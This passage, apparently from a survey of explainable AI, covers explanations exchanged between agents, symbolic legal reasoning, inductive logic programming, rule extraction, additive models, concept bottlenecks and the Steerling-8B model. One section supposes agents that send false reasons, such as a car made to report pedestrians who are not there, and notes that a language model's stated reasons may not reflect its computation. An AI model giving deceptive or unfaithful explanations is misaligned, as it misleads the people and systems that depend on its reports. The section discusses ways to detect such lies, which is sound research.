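The cars are also an easier case than the legal agents. A BDI agent acts on its beliefs and goals, so its log can record what produced an action, much as MYCIN's rule trace did, but a neural network has no such log. In a research roadmap from a 2025 workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, Rodriguez et al. list explainability in mixed environments as one of four key challenges.

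### What the requirement gives a neural agent

A logic-based agent's module mostly has to select and reword steps that the agent actually took. A neural agent's module has to produce symbols from a computation that has none, usually after training is over, so it is a post-hoc explainer. The explanation strategies in Ciatto and colleagues' 2020 framework include post-hoc methods such as extracting rules from trained networks and LIME, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to a particular output. Under Omicini's proposal, then, explanation is built into neural agents as a requirement, and also through use when the agents act on the explanations they receive, but it is not part of their structure.

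The module can therefore mislead in the same way as the bank's letter. In the deposit case, it could have cited the quick new tenancy even if the network had based its prediction on the name of a court in a city where landlords find new tenants quickly.

One reply is that a planned module can have better access to the agent than an outside explainer has. Ciatto and colleagues distinguish *pedagogical* strategies, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, from *decompositional* ones, which can also use its internals. An applicant's lawyer may have only the inputs and outputs, but the engineers who build an agent can give its module full access to the internals too. Omicini asks for a module that matches the agent's own process but doesn't specify how to build one.

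A better reply is that an unfaithful explanation can be good enough for this kind of cooperation, provided the receiver can check its content independently. The logic-based agent didn't need to know why the network made its prediction. It treated the report as a hint about the case, checked the file and found a fact that mattered under the statute. The joint proposal would have been just as sound if the network had relied on the name of the court. An unfaithful explanation would not be good enough for someone auditing the network for bias towards certain courts.

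So an explanation produced post hoc may still be suitable for use between machines. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, present a post-hoc method that explains an agent's actions by the situations those actions help bring about. They expect it to help make possible explanations that are useful to agents as well as people.

### When the receiver cannot use the explanation

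Omicini's definition leaves out the receiver's understanding, so an agent could satisfy it and still leave the legal agents deadlocked. Suppose the neural agent's module had sent a list of weights for 300 phrases found in old judgments. It would have satisfied the definition by changing the signs, but the logic-based agent would have learned nothing about the deposit.

The narrow definition does help an engineer locate the fault, because she can check whether the sender produced a proper account before she asks whether the receiver had the knowledge to interpret it. The later work also brings the receiver back in, by requiring that an explanation be clear for a given agent and by including the Unclear message. *An Abstract Framework for Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (Ciatto, Calvaresi and colleagues, 2020), the short version of the framework, even defines explaining partly as making something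 easier to interpret, but only for "some agent", which could be the explainer itself.

A stricter approach is to judge an explanation by what its receiver does next. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol in which an agent that receives a prediction and an explanation replies by ratifying, refuting, revising or rejecting. A refutation counts as a sign of intelligibility, just as a confirmation does. In one example, neural networks detect features in a chest X-ray and a decision tree uses them to decide whether the patient has Covid. For one image, the system answered no and gave five reasons, including a low probability of cloudy patches in the lungs. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation failed to mention a cloudy area in the right upper lobe consistent with Covid. The radiologist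 disagreed with the explanation but understood it well enough to identify what was missing.

Behaviour is only indirect evidence of intelligibility, since an agent could ratify whatever it receives. Baskar and colleagues acknowledge that confirming or refuting an explanation doesn't always show that it was intelligible. Their case studies also suggest that expressing an explanation in logic may not be enough to make it intelligible, so adding a symbolic module may not solve the problem by itself.

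### Explanations from agents that may lie

Omicini turns to explanation partly because agents in open systems may be insincere. But an agent that would send a false conclusion could also send false reasons. Suppose Car A's owner wants more space on the road and has programmed it to report pedestrians who aren't there. In the exchange that Beaumont and colleagues describe, Car B checks what it is told against its own plans, not against the state of the road, so it would find a plan for pedestrians and brake.

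Even so, reasons give a receiver more to check than a bare conclusion does. How much more depends on the kind of reason:

- A receiver can verify each step of a logical proof for itself, so it doesn't matter whether the sender is honest about the steps. The premises still need checking.
- Claims about the world are open to outside evidence. Car B can look for the pedestrian once its view is clear.
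- Claims about the sender's own reasoning are the hardest to check, because the receiver usually has no access to it.

For claims of the last kind, it helps if the agent's platform writes the log automatically, as Beaumont and colleagues propose, because the agent then doesn't compose the record for each receiver. An owner who controls the platform could still tamper with the log. Questioning may also help. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) describes a dialogue designed for a person and a BDI agent, who reveal their traces to each other bit by bit until they find where the traces diverge or conclude that they agree. If two agents used it, a lying agent would have to keep a false trace consistent throughout the exchange, which is harder than inventing one reason.

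Receivers could also discount what they hear. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023) describes agents that dispute a claim by contributing arguments for and against it until they agree or give up. Each agent can learn a new argument from another and still decide privately how much weight to give it. But if that weight depends on who contributed the argument, the system again relies on reputation, which Omicini hoped to avoid.

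An agent can also mislead others without intending to. *Interpreting Agentic Systems (2026)* warns that the fluent reasons a language model gives for its output may not reflect the computation that produced it.

### Reasons in ordinary language

In 2020 Omicini expected that giving software human conversational skills would take decades. Language models now converse fluently, and agents built on them can send each other reasons in plain English without a special module or notation. This raises doubts about whether agents need a formal symbolic language for their explanations. It doesn't refute his claim that sharing needs symbols, because he lists ordinary language among the tools of representation.

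In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) used the protocol of Baskar and colleagues to have a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, diagnose X-rays and propose ways to synthesize drug molecules. Each message combined reasons in ordinary language with a formal tag. An agent ratified if it agreed with both the other's answer and its explanation. If it agreed with only one, it revised its own position or, failing that, refuted the other's. If it agreed with neither, it could eventually reject. A session counted as intelligible both ways if each side ratified or revised at least once and neither rejected.

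When a database of human-written answers took the human's place, 19 of 20 X-ray sessions and 18 of 20 drug sessions met this standard. In further drug sessions with two human chemists, 19 of 20 met it with one chemist and 17 of 20 with the other. These results show that ordinary-language reasons can work inside a formal protocol, but the standard is lenient. The database was also treated as always correct and could not revise its answers, so those runs resemble a student working with an answer key more than two agents persuading each other. None of the sessions paired two language-model agents that both had something to learn.

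The experiment also shows that a formal notation would add a definition of agreement between explanations that a program can check. Baskar and colleagues give such a definition for logical clauses. For ordinary language, they expected that developers might need models trained on data. Mestha and colleagues did use a second language model to judge whether two reports were consistent, but that model can make mistakes of its own.

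Whether the formal version is worth the effort depends on which agents have to cooperate. The logic-based agent in the deposit case still needs it, because that agent can't derive anything from an English sentence until something translates the sentence into a formula. Two language-model agents can use the English sentence directly, so for them a formal notation would be worth the effort only if it made errors and lies easier to catch.

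## The case for symbolic methods

Two language models can exchange reasons in plain English, so a formal notation must be useful for more than communication. Its defenders make four arguments. People can check each step of a symbolic explanation. The parts of the explanation keep their meaning in new combinations, so a program can explain why it did not reach some other answer. An expert can correct one rule and know in advance what will change. Finally, people already reason and give instructions in symbols.

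### Five rules about a stolen handbag

Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, translated parts of the Italian Criminal Code into logical rules. Under one of them, a theft with violence against the object is snatch theft, unless the thief also uses violence against the person, which makes it robbery. The outcome can depend on how closely the object clung to the victim's body. A simplified and partly invented version needs five rules:

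1. If someone takes an object without the owner's consent, it is theft.
2. If the thief pulls the object off the owner's body, he uses violence against the object.
3. If it is theft with violence against the object, it is snatch theft, unless he uses violence against the owner.
4. If it is theft with violence against the owner, it is robbery.
5. If the thief pulls off an object that is tight against the owner's body, he uses violence against the owner.

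A man on a scooter pulls a handbag off a woman's shoulder and rides away. The strap was loose. The program reasons as follows:

- He took the bag without her consent, so it is theft (rule 1).
- He pulled it off her shoulder, so he used violence against the object (rule 2).
- The strap was loose, so rule 5 does not apply, and no other rule establishes violence against the owner.
- It is therefore snatch theft (rule 3).

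The man's lawyer can check each line against the statute and the witness statements. If she shows that the woman had lent him the bag, rule 1 does not apply and the conclusion no longer follows.

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes an explanation of this kind as a minimal part of the program's knowledge that is enough to yield the answer. If a knowledge base *KB* and some information *i* together yield an outcome *o*, the explanation is a set *KB′* ⊆ *KB* for which *KB′* ∪ {*i*} ⊢ *o*, and which no longer yields *o* if any rule is removed. For the handbag, *KB′* contains rules 1, 2 and 3. Because rule 3 contains an "unless", these three rules alone would still give snatch theft if the strap were tight, although all five together would give robbery. The explanation therefore also has to record that nothing established violence against the owner.

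Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, points out that a proof justifies its conclusion regardless of the search that produced it, so the lawyer doesn't need to know how the program found these steps. The proof doesn't establish the facts it starts from, and Platzer would leave some of those, such as whether a photograph shows a wet road, to neural networks.

Symbolic programs don't always print such a derivation. The solver that Dovier and colleagues used outputs only its conclusions, so they added a separate tool, xASP, which draws a graph of the rules behind each one. Čyras and colleagues warn that being symbolic is not enough to make a modern reasoning system explainable.

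### Why it was not robbery

The prosecutor asks why the program did not conclude that it was robbery. The program looks for rules that conclude robbery and finds only rule 4, which requires theft and violence against the owner. It has already established theft, but only rule 5 could establish violence against the owner, and that rule requires a tight object. The program can therefore answer that it was not robbery because the strap was loose.

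She then asks what would have followed if the woman had wound the strap tightly around her wrist. Rule 5 would apply, the exception would exclude snatch theft, and the act would be robbery under rule 4.

The program can answer both questions because "violence against the owner" means the same thing in rules 3, 4 and 5. Each symbol has a meaning, and those meanings determine the meaning of any combination, a property Platzer calls compositionality. A single weight in a neural network has no such meaning. A user can still change one input to a network and see whether the output changes, but this doesn't show her the steps that connect the two.

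In *Questioning the AI* (2020), practitioners complained that the available techniques explained "why" but not "why not". One practitioner could learn from LIME's scores for input features that a garment would not sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold.

Rules can also cover several possibilities at once. How closely a bag clung to its owner is vague, so Dovier and colleagues' program works out a separate answer for each degree of closeness. If a photograph later shows a gap between the bag and the victim's waist, the user adds that fact and the program discards the answers that conflict with it.

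### Correcting one rule

In a later case the strap is again loose, but the thief's pull throws the owner to the ground. The program still classifies this as snatch theft. A judge objects that throwing someone to the ground is violence against them. An expert reads the derivation, sees that no rule mentions a fall, and extends rule 5 to cover a thief whose pull throws the owner to the ground.

The expert can predict the effect before running the program. Verdicts can change only in cases where the owner fell, and they can change only from snatch theft to robbery, because only rules 3 and 4 depend on violence against the owner. If a neural network had made the same mistake, its developers could retrain it on cases involving falls. But training adjusts weights that affect other verdicts too, so they would have to test many other cases to see what else had changed. Predictions like the expert's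 are easy with five rules and much harder with several thousand.

A program can also suggest the correction. Čyras and colleagues describe one that reroutes traffic through a telephone network. When it can't find a route that meets every requirement, it can identify a minimal set of the operator's preferences to relax, such as a limit on the number of hops. They call such explanations *actionable* and say that they are not yet common in symbolic AI.

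An expert can correct the system by editing its rules only if those rules compute the verdict. If the five rules were a surrogate for a neural network, the expert could extend rule 5 and the network would still return snatch theft. A faithful derivation and a reliable "why not" answer also require that the rules compute the verdict.

### A symbolic interface for any system

The argument from how people communicate applies however a system computes its answers. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, people who shared no symbols with a machine would have to learn its internal representations or exchange raw data with it, such as images and videos. For example, a gardener who wants a delivery robot to stay off the flower beds can say so in one sentence if the robot shares her symbols. Otherwise, she might have to watch pairs of videos of the robot's routes and pick the better one each time,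 until the robot could infer the rule from her choices.

Kambhampati and colleagues think this puts too heavy a load on people once tasks become complex, and suggest that the same load may have led humans to develop symbolic language. They note that people invent terms even for skills that are hard to put into words, such as moves in basketball.

They therefore propose adding a layer of symbols between the user and the machine. The symbols must already mean something to the user, since abstractions that a machine develops for its own efficiency may not match human ones. Building the layer involves three tasks:

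- *Collecting concepts.* These can come from the user, the developers or documents about the subject.
- *Grounding them.* For each concept, developers can train a classifier on positive and negative examples so that it recognizes the concept in the machine's data. For everyday objects, existing image-recognition tools may be enough.
- *Adding missing concepts.* When the system finds that its vocabulary is too small, it should ask for help, perhaps by highlighting the part of an image that it cannot describe. A machine that outperforms people might have to teach them new concepts.

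The symbolic layer carries advice as well as explanations. In a system called EXPAND, a person training an agent names the objects that matter for a decision, and an object detector locates them in the image. The agent still learns from pixels. Another system, SERLfD, infers which of a person's concepts explain their demonstration of a robotic task.

Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that grounding will always be noisy. The gardener's robot, for example, might report that it avoided a flower bed when it had actually avoided a patch of lawn that its classifier misclassified.

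Their claim is weaker than the others made for symbolic methods because it concerns only communication, for which a post-hoc explanation in the user's vocabulary would be enough. Evidence that people need symbols to talk to machines therefore supports their proposal, but doesn't show that the machine's own reasoning should be symbolic.

### Systems without explicit knowledge

In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues make the stronger claim that systems based on machine learning can't explain themselves because they are usually black boxes. They accuse explainable-AI researchers of avoiding the problem by redefining "explanation" as a rationale generated afterwards that may not be the actual reason for the output.

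They do not ask for explanations everywhere. People happily use search engines without them, and asking a robot exactly how it keeps its balance would be pointless. Their own agents use learned components to recognize objects and move about, and language models where explanation is unnecessary or mistakes would not make the agent unreliable. The agents rely mainly on explicit knowledge to interpret what they perceive and decide what to do.

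In one demonstration, a man named Danny asks a simulated ground vehicle, which leads a team with a drone, to find the keys he lost in his apartment. The vehicle translates his request into a formal representation and selects a plan for finding lost objects. The plan requires it to know what the object is, what it looks like and where someone last saw it. Danny has told it only the first, so it asks him for the other two. Panels on the screen show this reasoning in English as it happens. When the vehicle finds the keys, it phrases its reports differently for the drone and for Danny, since the robots use compass directions and most people prefer phrases like "behind the couch".

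The panels do not show how the robots move through each part of the apartment, because components without explicit knowledge control this movement. The demonstration shows that an agent can display the knowledge behind its decisions, but it does not test whether the display helps anyone.

Walid Saba argues in BLOG@CACM's *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation* that an agent can explain a process if and only if it understands it. He compares two agents that calculate 3 × (5 + 2). One has definitions of addition and multiplication, so it can explain that multiplying 7 by 3 means adding three sevens, and can do the same for any numbers. The other has learned from examples and looks for the most similar expression it has seen. It may answer 21, but it can't explain why and is unreliable with unfamiliar expressions. Saba concludes that neural networks of any size will never explain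 or truly generalize, because they break their inputs into tiny, meaningless features.

Saba's evidence that networks cannot reason includes the failure of OpenAI's o1 on a sliding-tile puzzle, but o1 dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to what the models of 2026 can do. A system can also generalize without being able to explain its results. A pocket calculator multiplies numbers it has never processed and explains nothing, and Swartout's digitalis program could perform well without the knowledge needed to justify its advice. Saba's example better supports a narrower point, that an agent with explicit definitions can cite them when someone asks why.

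### Programs that have to teach

Donald Michie, who worked on machine learning in Edinburgh, judged learning programs partly by what they gave their users. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, listed intelligibility to the user as a further goal of machine learning, alongside information that is more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper. In 1988 he proposed three criteria, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarize as follows:

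| Criterion | What the program must do |
|---|---|
| Weak | Predict better as it receives more data |
| Strong | Also state what it has learned in symbolic form |
| Ultra-strong | Also teach it to a person, who then performs better than by studying the data alone |

Muggleton and colleagues argue that researchers later defined machine learning by accuracy alone because they could easily measure accuracy but not comprehensibility, and that this favoured statistical methods. They propose measuring comprehensibility the way schools test reading. People study a logic program briefly, then answer questions about it, and their average score is the program's comprehensibility. One sample program defines the grandparent relation under a meaningless name and includes the facts that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. The reader has to work out whether the relation holds between John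 and Harry.

The ultra-strong criterion requires more than symbols, since a program could print correct rules that nobody can use. In tests, Muggleton and colleagues found that a learned definition helped people, while Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that some learned rules made people perform worse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) nevertheless recommends ultra-strong learning as a central objective for programs that do science.

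### Learning rules from examples

Somebody has to write the rules that a symbolic program uses. Dovier and colleagues encoded the Italian statutes by hand and consulted legal experts. When they asked ChatGPT to encode the idea of an object clinging to a victim's body, the result missed the legal meaning. Other approaches combine rules with learning from data.

*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) learns the rules themselves. The user supplies background knowledge *B*, a set of positive examples *E*⁺ and a set of negative examples *E*⁻. The system looks for a set of rules *H* that, together with *B*, logically implies every example in *E*⁺ and none in *E*⁻. When no set of rules fits perfectly, many systems accept one that comes close. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, illustrate the task with four people:

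| Person | Lego builder by trade | Enjoys lego | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob | yes | no | no |
| Claire | no | yes | no |
| Dave | no | no | no |

One way to search is to start with a rule that is too general and add conditions to it. "Everyone is happy" is wrong about Bob, Claire and Dave. Limiting it to lego builders excludes Claire and Dave but not Bob. Adding that the person must enjoy lego leaves only Alice, so the system outputs:

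`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". Without Claire in the data, the shorter rule that everyone who enjoys lego is happy would also have fitted. That rule would have been just as easy to read, and a reader who knew Claire could have objected to it.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) systems can learn from few examples, sometimes only one, and can reuse what they learn as background knowledge for later tasks. Given the words "machine", "learning" and "algorithm" and the last letter of each, a system can learn two rules for finding the last item in a list. If nothing follows the first item, that item is the last. Otherwise, the last item of the list is the last item of whatever follows the first. These rules work for lists of any length. But the user has to supply suitable background knowledge and restrict the form of the rules,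 because there are otherwise infinitely many possible rules.

Dovier and colleagues use inductive logic programming to learn rules from past verdicts. In Italy, these verdicts can guide a judge but are not part of the legal code. The program marks the learned rules so that users can see whether an outcome rests on earlier judgments or only on the statute.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) builds explanation into a system's structure when the rules it learns make the decisions. This is true even if a neural network found the rules. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026), for example, describes a pretrained model that produces readable rules for new subjects without further training. Researchers can also use ILP to add explanations afterwards. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes learning rules from records of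 what an agent did in each situation. These rules are a post-hoc explanation because they describe the agent's behaviour but do not control it.

### Extracting rules from a trained network

*Rule extraction* means deriving rules from a finished network, as the bank did when it built its surrogate. Suppose a court service has a network that distinguishes robbery from snatch theft, and a developer extracts rules from the network's answers on 1,000 past cases. She ignores the actual verdicts because she wants the rules to describe the network, not the law.

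*Fidelity* is the share of cases on which the rules and the network agree, so 950 matching answers out of 1,000 give a fidelity of 0.95. Accuracy is the share of cases on which the answer matches the actual verdict. Suppose the network is right in 900 cases. The rules are then right in 950 if the network was wrong in all 50 cases where they disagree, but in only 850 if it was right in all 50. A single fidelity score can also hide a serious gap. If the owner fell in only 60 of the 1,000 cases, the rules could disagree with the network on 50 of those and still score 0.95.

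In their 2024 review, Ciatto and colleagues analysed 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge and checked whether runnable software existed for each. They value extraction mainly as a way to inspect a network. The extracted rules are a post-hoc explanation while the network makes the decisions. If the court service were satisfied with the rules' accuracy, it could replace the network with them, and the explanation would then be built into the system's structure.

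### Injecting rules during training

*Rule injection* works in the opposite direction, by making a network follow rules that people have written. One common way is to add a penalty for breaking a rule. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce an error *E* on the examples. With injection, it reduces

*E* + λ*P*

where *P* measures how badly the network's outputs break the rule and λ sets how much that matters. By rules 4 and 5, a theft in which the thief pulls off a tight object is robbery. If the network gives such a case a 0.3 probability of robbery, *P* could be 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and training will push the probability up.

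Ciatto and colleagues analysed 117 injection methods, which they value as a way to control a network, but controlling a network does not explain it. The trained network still computes with numbers that nobody can interpret, and a penalty makes it less likely to break the rule but does not guarantee that it will follow the rule in a new case. Injection alone therefore does not build explanation into the network's structure, although a developer can combine it with extraction. She could inject the rule about tight objects, extract rules from the trained network and check whether that rule is among them. If it is missing, either the training did not work or the extraction failed to recover the rule, and she can find out which by testing the network on cases with tight straps.

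## The case for learned models that can be read directly

Rudin would train a model that people can read from the start, rather than extract rules from a finished network. That model could be a list of rules, a sum of curves, or a neural network with named parts. People who take this position want explanation built into the model's structure, and they don't mind whether that structure is symbolic.

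### Replacing the model instead of explaining it

Rudin's 2019 argument concerns high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment. If a simpler model used to explain an opaque one gave the same answer in every case, it could replace the opaque model. If it sometimes gives a different answer, it misrepresents the opaque model in those cases, and a reader can't tell whether hers is among them. The bank's surrogate disagreed with the network on 500 of its 10,000 old applications. In those cases the three rules supported the opposite decision, so they could not give a true reason for the network's decision.

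Rudin's argument works best against surrogate models, which imitate the network they explain. An auditor who only wants to know whether the bank's network uses postcodes does not need a surrogate. The auditor can change the postcode on a few hundred applications and count how many decisions change. Rudin's conclusion also depends on the factual claim that a readable model of similar accuracy usually exists, and most of the dispute is about that claim.

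Her best-known evidence is the rule list from Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, whose questionnaire has more than a hundred items. It is an alternative to COMPAS, not an explanation of its scores. A defendant can check the three rules against his own record, whereas a typing error may go unnoticed when the form is long and the formula is secret. He can also see that the list counts his age and sex against him, and argue that it shouldn't. But both models were right only about two times in three, so the example shows that a simple model can match a complex one on a task where neither predicts well.

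Rudin's more general reason for optimism is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Statisticians call these models the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use the same fact against post-hoc explanation. They argue that even a faithful account of an opaque model describes one arbitrary member of the set, and another training run could have produced an equally accurate model that works differently.

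### Adding up curves

An *additive model* computes its output as a sum of separate contributions, one for each input:

*F*(*x*) = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Each *f* is a curve that training fits to the data, so a reader can plot it and see how the output changes with that input alone. The idea dates from the 1980s. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that later versions replaced the original smooth curves with small neural networks or many small decision trees, and added terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can still plot as a coloured grid.

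The standard example is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network made the best predictions, but a program that learned rules from the same data produced one saying that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Asthma is actually dangerous for someone with pneumonia. The patients with asthma had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers decided the network was too risky to use, because it had probably learned the same pattern along with others that nobody could find.

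Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with an additive model. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried, and the asthma pattern was visible as one of its terms. In an invented example, *f*₀ is −2.5, a patient's age adds 0.9 and her asthma adds −0.6, for a total *F* of −2.2. The model converts this to a 10 percent risk of death with the formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*F*</sup>). A doctor could set the asthma term to zero without changing anything else in the model, which would raise the total to −1.6 and the risk to 17 percent.

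The doctors could see from the curve what the model had learned, but not why patients with asthma survived. They had to supply the reason themselves, much as Clancey had to find out why MYCIN withheld tetracycline from young children. The data also doesn't contain the right value for the asthma term. Zero is safer than −0.6, but the real risk for an untreated patient with asthma is presumably higher than even zero implies.

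Caruana's result is over ten years old, and both kinds of model have improved since. The broadest recent comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), tested seven kinds of additive model against seven commonly used alternatives on twenty sets of tabular data (rows and columns, like the bank's). It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But opaque models are still improving. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) reported that a large pretrained network beat carefully tuned decision-tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. It seems reasonable for a bank or hospital to try an additive model early and give it up only if an opaque one does clearly better on the organisation's own data.

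### Concept bottlenecks

Additive models are of little use for a photograph, because a curve for the brightness of one pixel tells nobody anything. For such inputs designers can use a concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced in its standard form in 2020. One function, φ, maps the input *x* to a list of concept scores *c*, and another, ψ, computes the output *y* from those scores alone:

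*c* = φ(*x*),  *y* = ψ(*c*)

Suppose the bank's network reads scanned payslips and statements and computes two concepts between 0 and 1. The decision is then a weighted sum, and the bank refuses the loan if the result is above zero:

*y* = 2 × heavy debt + 3 × unsteady income − 2.5

An applicant scores 0.3 for heavy debt and 0.9 for unsteady income, so *y* = 0.6 + 2.7 − 2.5 = 0.8, and the bank refuses the loan. A loan officer looks at the concept scores and is surprised by the 0.9. The applicant's payslips carry two company names, but only because the employer changed its name in March. The officer replaces 0.9 with 0.1, *y* falls to −1.6, and the bank grants the loan. She could correct the mistaken score and have the model recompute the decision, whereas with an ordinary network she could only have overruled it.

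The drawback is that ψ receives only the concepts. If savings matter and nobody included a concept for them, the model can't use them, even if the statements show them clearly. Gao and colleagues report that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason. Designers have therefore added a *side channel*, a set of unnamed numbers that also reaches ψ. This restores accuracy, but the named concepts are then only part of the reason for the output.

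A subtler problem is *leakage*, where a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. If the bank trains φ and ψ together, training favours any concept score that improves the final decision. Two applicants with the same debts and equally irregular incomes might then get 0.60 and 0.68 for "unsteady income", because borrowers in one applicant's district default more often. Their totals are −0.10 and 0.14, so one gets a loan and the other doesn't. The arithmetic from concept to decision is exact in both cases, but the label "unsteady income" is false, since the difference between the scores comes from the applicants' postcodes. Koh's remedy was to train φ separately, on concept labels only, so that the final decision doesn't influence the scores.

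### Networks with most weights at zero

Another approach leaves the concepts unnamed but makes the network's connections simple enough to follow. In an ordinary network, each unit may take input from thousands of others, so tracing one output means tracing nearly the whole network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI in November 2025, describes small language models trained with the great majority of their weights fixed at zero, so that each unit keeps only a few connections.

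The researchers then chose simple tasks in Python code and, for each one, removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the opening and closing marks must match. The part of the model that remained was small enough to describe in full. Early units detect a quotation mark and record which kind it is. A later step looks back to the opening mark and copies its kind to the current position, and the model then outputs the matching mark.

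At the same level of general performance, such circuits were roughly sixteen times smaller than the ones the researchers found in ordinary networks. But making the weights sparser also made the models less capable, and the researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. They had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while widely used language models have billions. The sparse structure is built in, but to explain an answer, someone still has to isolate the circuit and work out what its units do, which took specialists considerable effort even for tasks as small as closing a quotation.

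### A language model with named concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, applies the concept bottleneck at a much larger scale. Guide Labs, the company that made it, also runs Clarity, a product built on the model. Nearly all the published evidence about Steerling-8B comes from people with a commercial interest in the result. The company has released the weights, so outside researchers can test its claims, and their findings should count for more than the company's own scores.

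The model fills in blanks in blocks of 64 tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models work with. For each token, Madsen and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. A transformer, the usual network design for language models, reads the text and produces a *hidden state* *h*, a long list of numbers.
2. A small network scores 33,732 *known* concepts, which had labels before training began. The model keeps the top 32, multiplies each one's learned vector by its score, and adds up the results to get *k̂*.
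3. Another small network does the same for about 100,000 *unknown* concepts, which the model develops during training without any labels. It keeps the top 128, and their sum is *û*.
4. Whatever is left of the hidden state becomes the *residual*, ε = *h* − *k̂* − *û*.
5. The output layer gives each possible token *y* a score, using that token's own list of weights *W*<sub>y</sub>.

Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score splits into three parts:

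score(*y*) = *k̂*·*W*<sub>y</sub> + *û*·*W*<sub>y</sub> + ε·*W*<sub>y</sub>

Suppose the token "dose" scores 6.0 in a medical text. A known concept for pharmacology might contribute 2.5, one for clinical tone 0.5, the unknown concepts 2.2 and the residual 0.8. If a user deletes only the pharmacology term, the score drops to 3.5.

Nobody had a suitable list of concepts for text of every kind, so the team built one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with about 14 million distinct tags. The team grouped these by meaning, discarded incoherent groups, merged near-duplicates and had a language model name the remaining groups. They also added a few labels for tone, references to demographic groups, and safety. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text. Most of the 1.2 trillion training tokens came from Nemotron-CC-HQ, a filtered collection of web pages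 in which nearly half the text is machine-written rephrasing. The rest came from scientific papers, Wikipedia, mathematics and code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics and code, repaired weaknesses that had appeared during the main run.

Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), adds that the model can trace its output to the prompt and to the training data that "drove the output". The claim about training data is too strong. Madsen and colleagues explain that the system retrieves passages that resemble the output, and they do not claim that those passages influenced it.

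### How much passes through the named concepts

Guide Labs reports that over 84 percent of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module, and Madsen and colleagues report 88 percent after the extra training. Both figures combine known and unknown concepts, so they don't separate out the share that passes through concepts named in advance, which matters most to a reader. Someone has to examine an unknown concept after training to name it, which makes the name a post-hoc explanation.

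The measure also does not account for contributions that cancel. It adds the absolute sizes of the two concept parts and divides by the sum of the absolute sizes of all three parts. If the known concepts contributed 10, the unknown concepts −9 and the residual 1, the measure would be 19/20, or 95 percent, but the residual would account for half of the total score of 2.

The exact split also doesn't prove much on its own. The residual is whatever the concepts leave over, so the known concepts, unknown concepts and residual always add up to the original hidden state, even if the concept scores are nonsense. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a split with a dominant residual would be exact but uninformative. To make the split informative, they train the model with a penalty when the unknown concepts fail to reconstruct what the known ones miss, and they randomly switch off the residual so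 that the model can't depend on it.

The readable part is also only the last step. The concept module holds about 4 percent of the model's weights, and the transformer that determines which concepts are active is as opaque as any other. A user can learn that "dose" scored highly because the pharmacology concept was active, but not why that concept was active. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

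### The cost at the scale of language models

In the post *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (December 2025) describe the penalty for readability as small and fixed, so it does not grow as models get larger. The best evidence comes from Madsen and colleagues, who trained pairs of smaller models on the same data, one with the concept module and one without. The pairs covered a thousandfold range of computing power and included both ordinary word-by-word models and models that fill in blanks. As computing increased, prediction error fell at least as fast with the module as without it.

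This supports the claim within the tested range, but extrapolating beyond it is risky. The module has roughly the same number of concepts in small and large models, so it made up 89 percent of the weights in the smallest ones. This puts the smallest readable models at a disadvantage, which makes readable models seem to catch up quickly as they grow, as the paper points out. The fitted curves imply that, with unlimited computing, the readable models would have lower error than the opaque ones, but the uncertainty around those end points is too wide to take that seriously.

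At full size there is no matching pair, and the paper compares Steerling-8B with models from other groups. These are its average scores, in percent:

| Model | Before instruction training (7 tests) | After instruction training (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
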